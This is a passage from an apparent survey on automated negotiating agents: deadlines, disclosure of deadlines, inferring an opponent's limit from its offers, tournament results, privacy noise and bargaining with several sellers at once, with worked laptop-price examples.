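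If the seller may outlast the buyer, the buyer has to raise its offer to its limit by its deadline to be reasonably sure of a deal. So the party with the longer deadline takes the whole surplus, as in Sandholm and Vulkan's model. Unlike in that model, these agents also make offers between the extremes, so a party's gains or losses from delay affect how well it does.

How much a buyer loses by "conceding everything" depends on the outside option. A buyer who can get the item from a shop for $720 will concede only up to that price. *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining* (Hurkens and Vulkan, 2006) models the outside option as bargaining with another partner. Traders meet in random pairs and know each other's deadlines, and those who fail to agree return to the market to meet new partners if they have time left. Traders with long deadlines still do better than traders with short ones, and the mixture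 of deadlines can itself cause delay.

### More than one issue

When a negotiation covers several issues, a party can concede on one that matters little to it. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima and colleagues compare three procedures. The agents can bargain over all the issues as a single package, over each one separately but at the same time, or over one after another. The package procedure was best for each party in every setting they analysed, including those where the agents were unsure of each other's preferences. It was also the only procedure whose outcomes were always Pareto optimal, meaning no other deal could have made one side better off without hurting the other. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings reach the same conclusion elsewhere for agents unsure of each other's deadlines.

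Bargaining over several items as a package can help the party that a deadline puts at a disadvantage. Suppose two parties have two items to divide and time for two offers, and waiting for the second offer reduces the items' value by 10%. The opening party values the first item at $300 and the second at $100, while the other party values them the other way around. Because the other party can wait and make the last offer, the opening party has to give it $360 worth of the items to settle immediately. If they bargain item by item, the opening party keeps a tenth of each, worth $40 to it. In a package, it can give the other party all of the second item ($300) and 60% of the first ($60), and keep 40% of the first, worth $120. The package leaves the opening party $80 better off, even though the other party's threat to wait is just as strong.

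It is less clear whether such trades would also undo the waiting game. A concession on a minor issue is presumably weaker evidence of an early deadline than a concession on price, so it might be safer to make.

### What people do near a deadline

People often settle close to a deadline. A 1983 study of civil lawsuits found that 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day itself. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites that finding along with experiments by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988), in which people bargained freely within a fixed time. Agreements in those experiments clustered very near the end, and this pattern changed much less across conditions than other features of the results did. Giving the bargainers complete information hardly sped them up, according to the summary in *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019).

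Late agreement has several possible explanations, including that people need the time. Gneezy and colleagues therefore designed a game in which theory predicts that a deadline will reverse the outcome. A proposer offers a responder some of 25 tokens, worth five cents each. If the responder rejects the offer, the proposer must either raise it by at least one token or end the game, in which case both get nothing. With no deadline, a purely selfish proposer should keep raising its offer until the responder has 24 tokens, since one token is better than none. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, which the responder must accept or get nothing.

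The researchers ran this experiment with 96 people in the Boston area, mostly students. Each person played 25 games with changing partners and had no deadline, three minutes or one minute. The first two columns below follow from their reported results, and the last two count every failed game as zero for both sides.

| Condition | Games ending in a deal | Responder's tokens per deal | Responder's tokens per game | Proposer's tokens per game |
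|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 87% | 13.3 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Three minutes | 80% | 11.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| One minute | 78% | 10.5 | 8.2 | 11.3 |

The deadline moved tokens towards the proposer, as the theory predicted, but the result was far from the predicted 24. Proposers clearly held out until close to the deadline. Under the three-minute deadline, about three quarters of the deals came in the last 20 seconds, whereas without a deadline 42% came in the first 40 seconds. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final offer, so the delay came from the proposers.

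The last two columns show that with one minute to play, responders lost about 3.4 tokens per game compared with no deadline, while proposers gained only 1.1. The difference was lost in failed games, partly because time ran out far more often in the one-minute games. Selfish rationality also doesn't fully explain how proposers behaved. Without a deadline, when responders turned down 13 tokens, proposers ended the game about a fifth of the time and took nothing.

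The researchers also let the proposer abandon the first responder and turn to a second. Responders who reached a deal then got an average of 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute deadline, and almost no games failed. The second responder and the deadline each strengthened the proposer's position, and the two together strengthened it more than either alone.

Across a wider range of experiments, time pressure seems to make people more accommodating. Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998), in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, pooled earlier studies and found that people were more likely to concede, cooperate and reach agreement under high time pressure than under low. The effect on how people negotiated was larger when the deadline was near and when the negotiation was simple. It was weaker when the opponent was inflexible and used tough tactics. This is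 mildly reassuring, because an opponent trying to exploit a deadline would probably behave that way.

The increase in agreements is the opposite of what Gneezy and colleagues found. Their proposers could gain by making the other side wait until the last few seconds, and a minute is little time to recover from a mistake. A deadline that only makes both sides more eager to settle should produce more deals.

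Most of this research concerns people bargaining for themselves. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment in which time pressure made such people less competitive, but the effect depended on whether the negotiator had to answer to others. Someone bargaining for another person may therefore respond to a deadline differently from someone bargaining for themselves.

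### Whether to disclose a deadline

The case against hiding a deadline rests largely on the work of Don Moore. Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argued that negotiators wrongly expect disclosure to hurt them. *Using final deadlines strategically in negotiation* says that many practical guides recommend secrecy, and calls that advice incorrect. Secrecy would seem wise given Sandholm and Vulkan's model, in which a party with an early deadline loses everything.

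A later experiment varied the negotiators' time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's outside option was. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports that negotiators gained by revealing their final deadlines, whether their outside options were strong or weak. This appears to be the study that Francesca Gino and Moore published in 2008. After others questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers, her co-authors set up a website to record who had handled the data in their joint work. Moore (2024) states there, in *Living #140*, that Gino ran this study and collected and analysed its data. He links to the original materials and data and doesn't allege any fault in them, but a replication by someone else would make the result for different outside options much more convincing.

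The theory and the experiments conflict less than they seem to, because nobody discloses anything in Sandholm and Vulkan's model. As the laptop buyer's time runs out in that model, the seller is about to lose the sale too but doesn't know it. As far as the seller knows, the negotiation might go on for weeks, so it has no reason to give way, and the buyer has to concede. If the seller knew that the buyer would be gone in a minute, it would have as much to lose by holding out as the buyer. Disclosing a deadline therefore puts pressure on both sides instead of one. Esade's *Tik tok tactics*, which draws on Gino and Moore's research, similarly says that a final deadline hurts everyone involved.

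In the 100-day example, a party whose deadline is day 10 will outlast about 10% of opponents, so it can expect about 10% of the surplus by keeping its deadline secret. If disclosure led to something like the near-even split in Ma and Manove's game, it would get about half. A party whose deadline is day 80 can expect about 80% through secrecy, so it would lose by disclosing. On these assumptions, the weaker party should disclose its deadline, contrary to the usual advice.

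The opponent also has to believe the deadline is real. A buyer with a month to spare can claim that Friday is its last day, but a seller who has heard this before will wait until Monday to see if the buyer is still negotiating. A date in a contract or a flight booking is much harder to dismiss. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a party can strengthen its position by visibly limiting its own options, and a deadline that the other side can check does this without any effort from the party.

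Disclosing a deadline is still risky if the opponent can control the last offer. Gneezy's proposers and responders both knew exactly when time would run out, and the proposers used that knowledge to time their ultimatums. If the laptop buyer makes the final offer in round ten, disclosing the deadline should help, because the seller then has to choose between that offer and no sale, but if the seller makes the final offer, it will know when to demand $800. Disclosure is also risky when the opponent has other customers. Hurkens and Vulkan's traders know each other's deadlines, and those with less time still do worse because a partner with more time can find somebody else.

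Discounting differs from a deadline because delay may hurt only one side. A buyer who says "I can't buy after Friday" gives the seller a reason to settle by then, but a buyer who says that each day without a laptop costs it money does not. In the Rubinstein example, the buyer paid $34 more when the seller knew that the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 instead of 0.95.

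## How an opponent reads or outwaits a concession schedule

An opponent can profit from an agent's time-dependent tactic in two ways. It can estimate the agent's hidden limit from the offers so far and demand a price close to it, or it can refuse every offer until the schedule has raised them to the limit. Waiting requires no estimate of the limit, but the opponent has to accept before the agent leaves, so it needs some idea of when that will be.

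### Measuring exploitability

As a formula, exploitability is the difference between two payoffs:

exploitability = U(best reply, agent) − U(reference, agent)

U is the opponent's average gain, with no deal counting as zero. The best reply is the plan that gives the opponent the highest U against this agent. The reference is a plan the opponent would follow against anyone.

The laptop buyer with a beta of 0.5 raises its offers from $500 to $800 over ten rounds. A seller with a similar schedule, from $900 down to $600, sells to it for $708 and gains $108 of the $200 surplus. A seller who knows the buyer's schedule waits for round ten, sells for $800 and gains the full $200. The buyer's exploitability is therefore $92 relative to the first seller, or 46% of the surplus. It was $100 relative to a seller who settled for $700, so a measurement of exploitability means little without a description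 of the reference opponent.

Holding out can also break deals, which makes the principal's loss larger than the opponent's gain. Suppose the patient seller misses the buyer's last offer in a quarter of negotiations. Its average gain is then $150, $42 more than the reference seller's, while the buyer's average gain falls from $92 to zero. If the seller misses the last offer more than 46% of the time, it would gain more by not holding out. An opponent's uncertainty about the deadline therefore gives the agent some protection.

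### Working out the limit from two offers

Suppose the seller assumes that the buyer started at $500 and follows the polynomial formula. The buyer offers $512 in round two and $548 in round four, so it has conceded $12 and then $48, four times as much in twice the time. Under the formula, concessions grow in proportion to t^(1/β). That means 2^(1/β) = 4, so the exponent is 2 and beta is 0.5. For the concession in round two to be $12, the curve must be

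offer at time t = 500 + 3t²

The seller can now predict the buyer's later offers, such as $608 in round six, for as long as the buyer stays. It still doesn't know where the buyer will stop. The buyer reaches its limit at its deadline T, so the limit is 500 + 3T². A deadline of 8 rounds implies a limit of $692, 10 rounds imply $800, and 12 imply $932. Buyers with these three limits would all have made the same offers up to round four, so the seller can't tell them apart by analyzing those offers.

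A leaked deadline therefore reveals the limit price. If the seller learns that the buyer has ten rounds, it knows that the buyer will go to $800. Likewise, a seller who guesses the $800 limit from a shop's price can calculate that the deadline is round ten. The case for disclosing deadlines came mostly from experiments with people, who don't follow a formula. It may not carry over to an agent that does, because disclosing its deadline also discloses its limit.

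Suppose the seller considers deadlines of 8, 10 and 12 rounds equally likely. If it accepts the offer in round 8, it gains $92 for certain. Waiting for round 10 gives it a two-thirds chance of $200, or $133 on average, and waiting for round 12 gives it a one-third chance of $332, or $111 on average. Its best plan is therefore to wait for round 10. If it knew the deadline each time, it would gain $208 on average, so knowing the deadline is worth about $75.

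The deadline matters less when the buyer is a Conceder. With a beta of 2 and the same $800 limit at ten rounds, the three deadlines would imply limits of $768, $800 and $829. A Boulware agent hides its limit better than a Conceder does, but only while its deadline stays private.

The calculation assumed that the seller knew the opening price, but with a third offer the seller doesn't need to know it. The buyer offers $503, $512 and $548 in rounds one, two and four, so the increases are $9 and $36. The second increase is four times the first, so the exponent is again 2, and the seller can work backwards to an opening price of $500.

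The assumption of a pure power curve matters more. If the buyer rounds its offers to the nearest $10, the seller sees $510 in round two and $550 in round four. From these it calculates an exponent of 2.32 and, for a ten-round deadline, a limit of $920. By round eight it can use the rounded offers of $550 and $690, which give a limit of $792, so rounding protects the buyer only in the early rounds. Mixing in some imitation would probably protect the buyer better, because its offers would then depend partly on the seller's concessions.

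### Fitting schedules to longer series of offers

An opponent that doesn't know which formula the agent uses can try several. Hou's *Modelling Agents Behaviour in Automated Negotiation* (2004) does this with non-linear regression. The program guesses the unknown numbers in a formula, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between the predicted and actual offers. It fits polynomial, exponential and resource-dependent formulas at the same time and keeps the one that fits best. If none fits well, it assumes that the agent is imitating its opponent. According to a survey of opponent modelling, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2016), such searches can settle on numbers that fit better than any similar set but aren't the best overall. Hou's program reduces that risk by starting from several different guesses.

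Hou faced the same ambiguity as the laptop seller. Different starting guesses led to different estimates of the buyer's limit and deadline, all of which fitted the past offers almost perfectly. Hou therefore recorded the lowest estimated limit and added rules for recognising when a buyer had almost reached its real limit. One rule requires the estimated deadline to be within a fifth of a round of the present and the latest offer to be more than 98% of the estimated limit.

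In tests on 480 Boulware tactics, with prices ranging from 10 to 50, the estimated limit was within 1.84 of the real one in 95.5% of cases. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Hou derived the rules from the same 480 tactics and they apply only when the offers have nearly reached the limit. This is too late for a seller who wants to plan ahead, but it may be enough for one who is holding out and mainly needs to know when to accept.

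Hou then had a predicting seller negotiate with buyers that used nine kinds of tactic. It did much better than the seller's best ordinary tactic against time-dependent and resource-dependent buyers, and equally well against imitators. In one comparison, it scored 0.05 and the best ordinary tactic scored −0.06, a difference worth £1,100 if the seller's prices ranged from £10,000 to £20,000. Not all of these gains came from exploiting buyers, because the score included a charge for messages. In a third of the settings, no price was acceptable to both sides, and the seller could gain by recognising this and leaving early. When the charge was very high, prediction wasn't worthwhile, because the seller had to collect several offers before it could predict anything.

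An opponent can instead use Bayesian learning. It lists possible limits or deadlines, gives each a probability, and raises the probabilities of those that best predict the offers it receives. Bazaar, an early model from Zeng and Sycara's *Bayesian Learning in Negotiation*, learned the other side's limit price this way. Yu, Ren and Zhang (2013) object in *An adaptive bilateral negotiation model based on Bayesian learning* that Bazaar needed prior knowledge of how likely different limits were. Their method learns limits and deadlines together and can start by treating every combination as equally likely.

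Yu and colleagues draw a rectangle with the opponent's possible deadlines along one side and its possible limits along the other, then divide it into 16 to 400 cells. In each round, the learning agent picks a random point in every cell and finds the concession curve that ends there and best fits the opponent's past offers. A cell becomes more probable the more strongly its curve correlates with those offers. The agent then calculates its best response for each cell and combines the responses, giving more weight to those from more probable cells.

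They tested a learning buyer in 100 negotiations for each of four cell counts. The learning buyer averaged a higher utility than a buyer with a fixed schedule, and the advantage grew with the number of cells. They also reported three negotiations in detail:

| Seller's tactic | Seller's limit | Price without learning | Price with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware | $11.38 | $49.53 | $38.46 |
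| Linear | $17.82 | $48.57 | $22.34 |
| Conceder | $11.38 | $33.38 | $20.58 |

The Boulware seller did best relative to its limit, but its tactic may not be the reason. The buyer's deadline came four rounds before the seller's, and at that point the seller's schedule would still have set its price at about $30.

Bayesian learning doesn't resolve the ambiguity about the deadline either. If a seller starts by assigning equal probability to limits of $692, $800 and $932 for the laptop buyer, the probabilities will still be equal after the fourth offer, because all three limits predict that offer exactly. They change only if the buyer is still bargaining after round eight, which rules out the $692 limit. The method of Yu and colleagues similarly discards cells whose deadlines have passed. To narrow the possibilities sooner, the seller needs outside knowledge, such as which deadlines are common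 in that kind of purchase.

Once the opponent has estimated the other side's limit and deadline, it can use them to set its own concession schedule. Sim, Guo and Shi (2009) prove in *BLGAN* that a party with the longer deadline does best with a schedule that reaches the other side's limit exactly at the other side's deadline. For example, the laptop seller with eighteen rounds lost a sale by asking for $807 in round ten. Had it known the buyer's limit and deadline, it would have used an exponent of about 1.87 instead of 2 and asked for exactly $800 in that round.

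The program that Sim and colleagues built estimates the opponent's limit by Bayesian learning, then calculates the deadline from that estimate and three successive offers. In 50 random negotiations per setting, a seller using it averaged a utility of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for an older program that learned only the limit. The comparison is unfair because the older program weighted its own limit nine times as heavily as its estimate of the opponent's, so it conceded nearly everything regardless of what it learned. More usefully, the new program got higher utility when it estimated both the limit and the deadline than when it estimated only the limit. These averages leave out failed negotiations, which occurred mainly when deadlines were between 9 and 20 rounds.

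All these methods except the imitation fallback assume that the opponent follows a known formula. *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents* (2011), by Williams, Robu and colleagues, describes an agent that does not make this assumption. It had six minutes to negotiate over several issues. In every ten-second window, it recorded the offer it valued most by its own preferences. It then forecast later offers using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that extends a series into the future with a margin of error for each prediction. The agent picked the moment when it expected the offers to be worth most after discounting, and chose what to demand then by weighing the value of each demand against the chance of acceptance. It conceded in a straight line towards that demand, revising the forecast as it went.

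Williams and colleagues tested their forecasting agent against the top six agents from the 2010 negotiating-agent competition, in three scenarios with and without discounting, and repeated the tournament twenty times. On a score normalised within each scenario, it averaged 0.846, 23% above the runner-up. In the largest scenario, no rival reached more than 62% of its score, but in the smaller ones some rivals outscored it by up to 16%. They didn't test the same agent without its forecasts, so it's hard to know how much of the advantage came from prediction.

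Forecasting without a formula can also be less accurate. A straight line through the laptop buyer's first five offers predicts $659 for round ten, while the correct power curve gives $800. The Gaussian process can follow a recent bend in the offers, but its forecasts return towards a straight trend further ahead, so it would probably underestimate a Boulware agent's last concessions until shortly before they happened.

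### What happened when agents held out

The 2011 competition tested how much agents gained by holding firm. Eighteen teams entered, and eight agents reached the final. Both sides in each negotiation knew their shared three-minute deadline in advance, so neither had to infer it. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* includes a test of the finalists and some standard tactics against a Hardliner.

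The time-dependent tactics conceded fully to the Hardliner, an opponent that never concedes, whether beta was 0.2, 1 or 2. So did TheNegotiator, a finalist that behaved much like a Boulware agent. The analysis describes all four as "fully exploited". The other finalists generally stopped short of full concession. One of them, AgentK2, conceded less than halfway on average, which gave the Hardliner less but risked ending with no deal.

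Another finalist, BRAMAgent, demanded at least 70% of its maximum utility until second 175, then dropped its minimum to 20% for the last five seconds. An opponent that knew this schedule would have benefited from waiting. The competition's rules prevented agents from remembering earlier negotiations, so no opponent could learn the schedule from experience, but a supplier that deals with the same software every month could.

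The winner, HardHeaded, followed a mostly fixed schedule and conceded very little. It used a model of the opponent's preferences only to choose among packages that were about equally good for itself. Gahboninho came second, with an average utility of 0.740 to HardHeaded's 0.749. It began with small concessions to test whether the opponent was adapting to it. It then conceded almost nothing to opponents that adapted and gave way to those that stayed firm. IAMhaggler2011, the Gaussian-process agent that Williams and Robu entered, came third with 0.686.

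The scores from individual pairings help explain the ranking. Each figure below is the average utility of the agent in the left column:

| Agent | Against HardHeaded | Against Gahboninho | Against IAMhaggler2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.576 | 0.706 | 0.913 |
| Gahboninho | 0.574 | 0.713 | 0.912 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.776 |

IAMhaggler2011 made the most careful forecasts, yet it got little more than 0.6 against each of its two rivals, while they got more than 0.9. Good prediction doesn't prevent exploitation if the agent responds to a firm opponent by conceding. But conceding was also the better reply to HardHeaded, since IAMhaggler2011 got 0.611 against it and HardHeaded got only 0.576 against a copy of itself.

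Two firm agents did worst when their interests conflicted strongly. In a scenario about cutting a customer's electricity use, HardHeaded never reached a deal with a copy of itself, so both scored zero. The researchers compare this to the Hawk–Dove game, in which an aggressive player does well against one that yields and badly against another aggressive one. They also calculated what would happen if eight entrants could switch strategies to improve their scores. In the electricity scenario, seven ended up using Gahboninho and one using HardHeaded. The HardHeaded agent scored highest, but a Gahboninho agent that switched to HardHeaded would have lowered its own score.

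An agent can also rank higher in a tournament while earning less for its principal. Williams and colleagues tested a second version of their agent that took more risks and conceded more slowly. Its normalised score was 0.887, compared with 0.846 for the original, but its actual utility was lower, at 0.459 compared with 0.492. It ranked higher because it lowered its rivals' utility even more than its own. When each version negotiated with a copy of itself, the cautious original got 92% of the maximum available and the riskier version got 77%. A user who just wants a good deal should prefer the cautious version, at least against opponents like these.

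### Hiding the limit with random offers

An agent can add random amounts to its offers to make its limit harder to infer from a smooth concession curve. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) tested this on 3,000 simulated negotiations with private budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. The unprotected agents used the standard polynomial formula over three rounds. Rani trained three kinds of classifier to estimate the budget from a record of the negotiation. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the true budget on a normalised scale, which is $300 if the scale covers the full range of budgets.

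The classifiers were right in 81.7% to 83.3% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average budget. The task was easy because an unprotected agent offers its entire budget in round three, so anyone who sees that offer knows the budget. Rani also generated the negotiations from a single family of curves. Real agents that depart from those curves would probably be harder to read from their offers, although their response times might provide further clues.

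The protected agents added a random amount to each offer, varying it most at the start and less near the end. The aim was differential privacy, a guarantee that a small change in the hidden budget only slightly changes the probability of any observable series of offers. The classifiers' accuracy fell to between 32.5% and 40.2%.

With the protection, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0% to 90.4%, and negotiations took about 1.4 times as long. Rani reports a slight improvement in "Nash surplus", from 0.890 to 0.908, but defines this as the agreed price divided by the budget, so the increase is a loss for the buyer. Someone with a $5,000 budget would pay about $90 more on average.

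The fall in accuracy probably overstates the protection, because Rani trained the classifiers on unprotected agents and tested them on protected ones. An opponent who had seen the random offers before could learn to allow for them. Rani also tested an adversary that adapted to the new offers. It was 34.1% accurate, only 1.6 percentage points above the ordinary neural network, but two other classifiers that hadn't adapted scored 38.5% and 40.2%. Because the adaptive attack did worse than these simpler methods, its result is weak evidence of what a capable opponent could achieve.

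Another weakness is that whenever the random amount pushed an offer above the budget, the program cut it back to exactly the budget. An opponent who notices several offers at the same figure can guess that it is the budget. Rani acknowledges this, and the formal proof of privacy instead assumes that the program caps offers at a public ceiling, which may be higher than the budget. But the schedule still ends at the budget, so with a higher ceiling the random amounts would push some late offers above what the principal is willing to pay.

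Rani's adversaries also only watched. They couldn't refuse an offer to see what came next, and Rani leaves active opponents to future work. Random offers don't help much against an opponent who holds out, because the offers vary around a schedule that still reaches the budget in the last round.

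## Negotiating with several counterparts at once

Unlike random offers, a rival seller can lower the highest price on the buyer's concession schedule. If the laptop buyer might get the same machine elsewhere, it should no longer be willing to pay this seller up to $800.

Suppose the buyer is in concurrent negotiation with three sellers, each in a separate thread. The first thread will close before the other two sellers decide, and each of those two has an independent 50% chance of selling at $650. Both will refuse with probability 0.25, so a buyer who walks away from the first seller has a 75% chance of gaining $150 elsewhere. The fallback is worth

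0.75 × $150 = $112.50

and the buyer should pay the first seller at most $687.50. A seller with a $600 limit who refuses everything until round ten now gains $87.50 instead of $200.

A seller also gains less by waiting when the buyer has an alternative. If the buyer keeps a beta of 0.5 but ends its schedule at $687.50, it pays $657 to a seller whose price falls from $900 to $600 on a similar curve. A seller who waits for round ten gets $687.50, which is only $30.50 more, compared with a gain of $92 when the buyer had no alternative.

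Most of the benefit comes from the first alternative. One other seller with a 50% chance lowers the buyer's maximum to $725, two lower it to $687.50, three to about $669 and four to about $659.

A lower maximum protects the buyer from overpaying but not from missing the deal. If the first seller insists on $750, the buyer walks away, and a quarter of the time it ends up with no laptop. Walking away is right only if the $800 limit reflects everything the principal loses by going without. Someone who badly needs a laptop by Friday should have set a higher limit. With a limit of $1,000 and the same two sellers, the buyer could justify paying the first one up to $737.50.

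A fallback should also change the offers a negotiator makes before resorting to it. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, extend the belief-based method of Baarslag and colleagues by adding the fallback's value, multiplied by the probability that every offer fails, to the expected value of the offers. In their example, someone has time to propose only one restaurant to a friend. Fast food is worth 0.3 to the proposer and has a 90% chance of being accepted, while sushi is worth 0.9 and has a 20% chance. Without a fallback, fast food is the better proposal, with an expected value of 0.27 compared with 0.18 for sushi. If the proposer has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, sushi becomes better, with an expected value of 0.34 compared with 0.29 for fast food.

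The laptop buyer can make the same calculation for its final offer. If it still believes that the seller's chance of accepting rises evenly between $500 and $800, a fallback worth $112.50 lowers its best final offer from $650 to about $594. The seller won't accept less than $600, so the buyer falls $6 short and loses a deal it would otherwise have made.

The proof by Florijn and colleagues covers the case where the agent is certain to receive its fallback. They leave the case where the fallback depends on other negotiations that may fail for later work. A buyer that cares only about its average gain should be able to use the fallback's average value instead, provided that refusals in this negotiation give no information about the others.

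### What the coordinator does

A program that bargains with several counterparts at once usually has a coordinator, which gives each negotiation a limit price and a tactic and revises both when something happens in another negotiation. Rahwan and colleagues (2002) gave this job to a separate agent. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Concurrent Bilateral Negotiation* (Bagga, Paoletti and colleagues, 2020) puts the coordination inside the buyer's own program, so agents exchange fewer messages.

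Suppose the second laptop seller offers $670 and holds the offer open, while the third is still undecided. The buyer is now sure of $130 and has an even chance of $150, so the fallback rises to $140 and the coordinator cuts the first thread's limit from $687.50 to $660. If the second seller drops out, the fallback falls to $75 and the limit rises to $725. If both drop out, the limit returns to $800, and the first seller can again gain the full $200 by waiting.

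A watchful seller may notice these revisions. Under the original limit, a buyer with a beta of 0.5 offers $592 in round seven and $620 in round eight. If both alternatives disappear between those rounds and the coordinator immediately switches to the $800 schedule, the round-eight offer is $692. The seller could infer from the $100 increase from round seven that the buyer has lost its other options. Spreading the increase over the remaining rounds would hide the loss better, but the buyer might then run out of time before reaching a price the seller accepts.

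The coordinator can also use different tactics in different threads. It might use a Conceder tactic with one seller to get an acceptable offer early, then hold firm with the rest. That makes sense only if the early offer stays open or the buyer can accept it provisionally.

Nguyen and Jennings (2004) coordinated their threads with heuristics, rules of thumb that are not proven optimal. In 2012, Williams and colleagues published a strategy for concurrent negotiation, which Bagga and colleagues note also adapts to changes in the market.

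### When other sellers offer less protection

The maximum is $687.50 only if the buyer has time to try both other sellers after the first thread closes. If there is time to try only one, it is $725. If all three threads expire together and the buyer can't message another seller after hearing the first one's final demand, it is $800. A coordinator should therefore avoid leaving every thread open until the same deadline.

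Taking the sellers one after another avoids that problem but favours whoever comes last. With the same chances as before, the buyer's maximum is $687.50 for the first seller, $725 for the second and $800 for the third. If the third seller knows it is last, it can hold out for $800, so the buyer gains nothing by reaching it. The second seller is then effectively last and can also hold out for $800, and then so can the first. The buyer is protected only if at least some sellers don't know their place in the queue or aren't patient enough to hold out.

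The same problem can arise when the other two sellers bargain in parallel. Suppose that a seller raises its price from $650 to $800 when it learns that its rival has dropped out. The buyer gains from its fallback only if both sellers stay, and the chance of that is 25%. The fallback is therefore worth $37.50, and the buyer's maximum price in the first thread rises to $762.50. Telling a seller about its competitors may help the buyer while they are still bargaining, but the buyer has good reason not to reveal that they have left.

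The buyer's two alternative sellers may both drop out for the same reason. If each has a 50% chance of selling, but both depend on one wholesaler and always make the same decision, the chance that at least one will sell is still 50%, so two sellers protect the buyer no better than one. The first seller's refusal to lower its price may be a sign of a shortage that affects the other two.

#### Sending offers at the same time

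Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, study a platform that has already accepted a customer's order and has time for only one set of negotiations before the delivery deadline. The platform chooses how many sellers to approach and sets one maximum price for all of them. It weighs the profit from filling the order against the cost of each negotiation, the loss if no one sells, and the cost of turning away extra sellers who accept.

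If m sellers each accept with probability q, at least one accepts with probability

1 − (1 − q)^m

An extra negotiation thread helps only when all the others fail, so each one adds less than the last. But extra threads let the buyer offer less in each. Xu and Zhu prove that the buyer's best maximum price never rises as the number of threads increases, under some conditions on how sellers' limits are distributed.

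In the main example, sellers' price limits average 1. A buyer with one negotiation thread should set a maximum price of about 1.04. With 20 sellers available, the best plan is to approach 13 of them with a maximum of 0.65. Each seller has a 16% chance of accepting, so the buyer has a 90% chance that at least one will accept and fill the order. Across 1,944 combinations of market conditions, using one thread captured 61% of what the best plan gained over cancelling the order. Approaching every seller, or cancelling when that was better, captured 86%.

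About 2.1 sellers accept on average under the 13-thread plan, so the buyer has to turn away about 1.2 of them. In the example, each one it turns away reduces its payoff by only 0.05. Suppose each of the laptop buyer's sellers has a 50% chance of accepting a simultaneous final offer of $650. If the buyer can turn away surplus acceptances for free, a third seller adds $18.75 to its average gain. If turning each one away costs $50, the third seller adds nothing, and at $150 the second adds nothing either. A buyer that has to pay for every laptop it agrees to buy should send one offer at a time.

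Xu and Zhu also tested correlated limits among sellers. In a market with more widely spread limits, the best plan for independent sellers used 14 threads and earned an average profit of 0.519. With a correlation of 0.7 between sellers, the same plan earned 0.042. A plan that allowed for the correlation earned 0.169. It moved the buyer back towards conceding, with four threads instead of 14 and a maximum price of about 0.83 instead of 0.58.

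In the researchers' model, sellers only accept or refuse the maximum price. The model doesn't include sellers who refuse early offers to see whether the buyer will raise them, and the researchers didn't test language models.

#### Paying to withdraw

A provisional agreement gives the buyer some protection without requiring it to turn down a deal. Suppose the first seller lets the buyer withdraw later for a $20 fee. The buyer can then reasonably agree to a price as high as $740. Three times out of four, another seller accepts $650, so the buyer pays the fee and gains $130. Otherwise it keeps the first deal and gains $60. Its average gain is $112.50, the same as if it had refused the first deal.

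The first seller gains an average of $50 from this arrangement, less than the $87.50 it would gain from a firm sale at $687.50, so it should prefer the lower firm price or ask for a bigger fee. Once the fee reaches $37.50, the right to withdraw no longer raises the price the buyer should accept.

Nguyen and Jennings addressed this problem in *Managing commitments in multiple concurrent negotiations* (2005). The protocol that Bagga and colleagues adopted from Alrayes and colleagues has separate moves for reserving an item, confirming a purchase and cancelling, so an agent can hold a tentative deal while bargaining elsewhere. The value of doing so depends on the cancellation terms.

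### Tests of coordinated buyers

Bagga and colleagues compared several coordinated buyers in a simulated market for second-hand laptops. One used a strategy from Williams and colleagues (2012), another used CONAN (Alrayes and colleagues, 2018), and a third, ANEGMA, learned from its own negotiations. The sellers used time-dependent or imitative tactics from Faratin and colleagues (1998). Traders could enter or leave the market at any time.

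The researchers first ran the CONAN buyer in 81 market settings. They varied the number of traders from 8 to 50, the ratio of buyers to sellers, the overlap between their price ranges, and the buyer's deadline, which ranged from 30 to 210 seconds. They had predicted that all four would considerably affect how often the buyer made a deal. The number of traders and the price overlap did, but the ratio and the deadline had comparatively little effect.

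Short deadlines may still have raised the prices the buyer paid. Each seller also had the same deadline as the buyer, so the results don't cover sellers who can outlast the buyer, which is when a private deadline should hurt a buyer most.

To build ANEGMA, Bagga and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate CONAN and the Williams strategy. The networks received seven inputs, including the number of sellers, the number of competing buyers, the best offer so far and the time left. They reproduced the original strategies' choices with 93% to 98% accuracy on the training data. The researchers then improved the networks over another 500 simulations using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to the rewards they bring.

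The table gives results against sellers using a Conceder tactic, with deadlines of 151 to 210 seconds and a 60% overlap between price ranges. Utility is the buyer's gain as a fraction of the distance between its opening price and its limit, averaged over successful negotiations only.

| Buyer | Utility | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average time to a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams strategy | 0.18 | 78.2% | 177 seconds |
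| CONAN | 0.27 | 80.8% | 173 seconds |
| ANEGMA, first trained to imitate CONAN | 0.29 | 87.1% | 68 seconds |
| ANEGMA, started at random | −0.38 | 64.5% | 0.8 seconds |

CONAN's deals came late in the available time, so negotiating with several counterparts at once didn't by itself lead to early agreement. The ANEGMA buyer that began by imitating CONAN finished much sooner and did slightly better on price. But its speed advantage wasn't consistent, since the same kind of buyer took 171 seconds against the same kind of seller when the price ranges overlapped completely.

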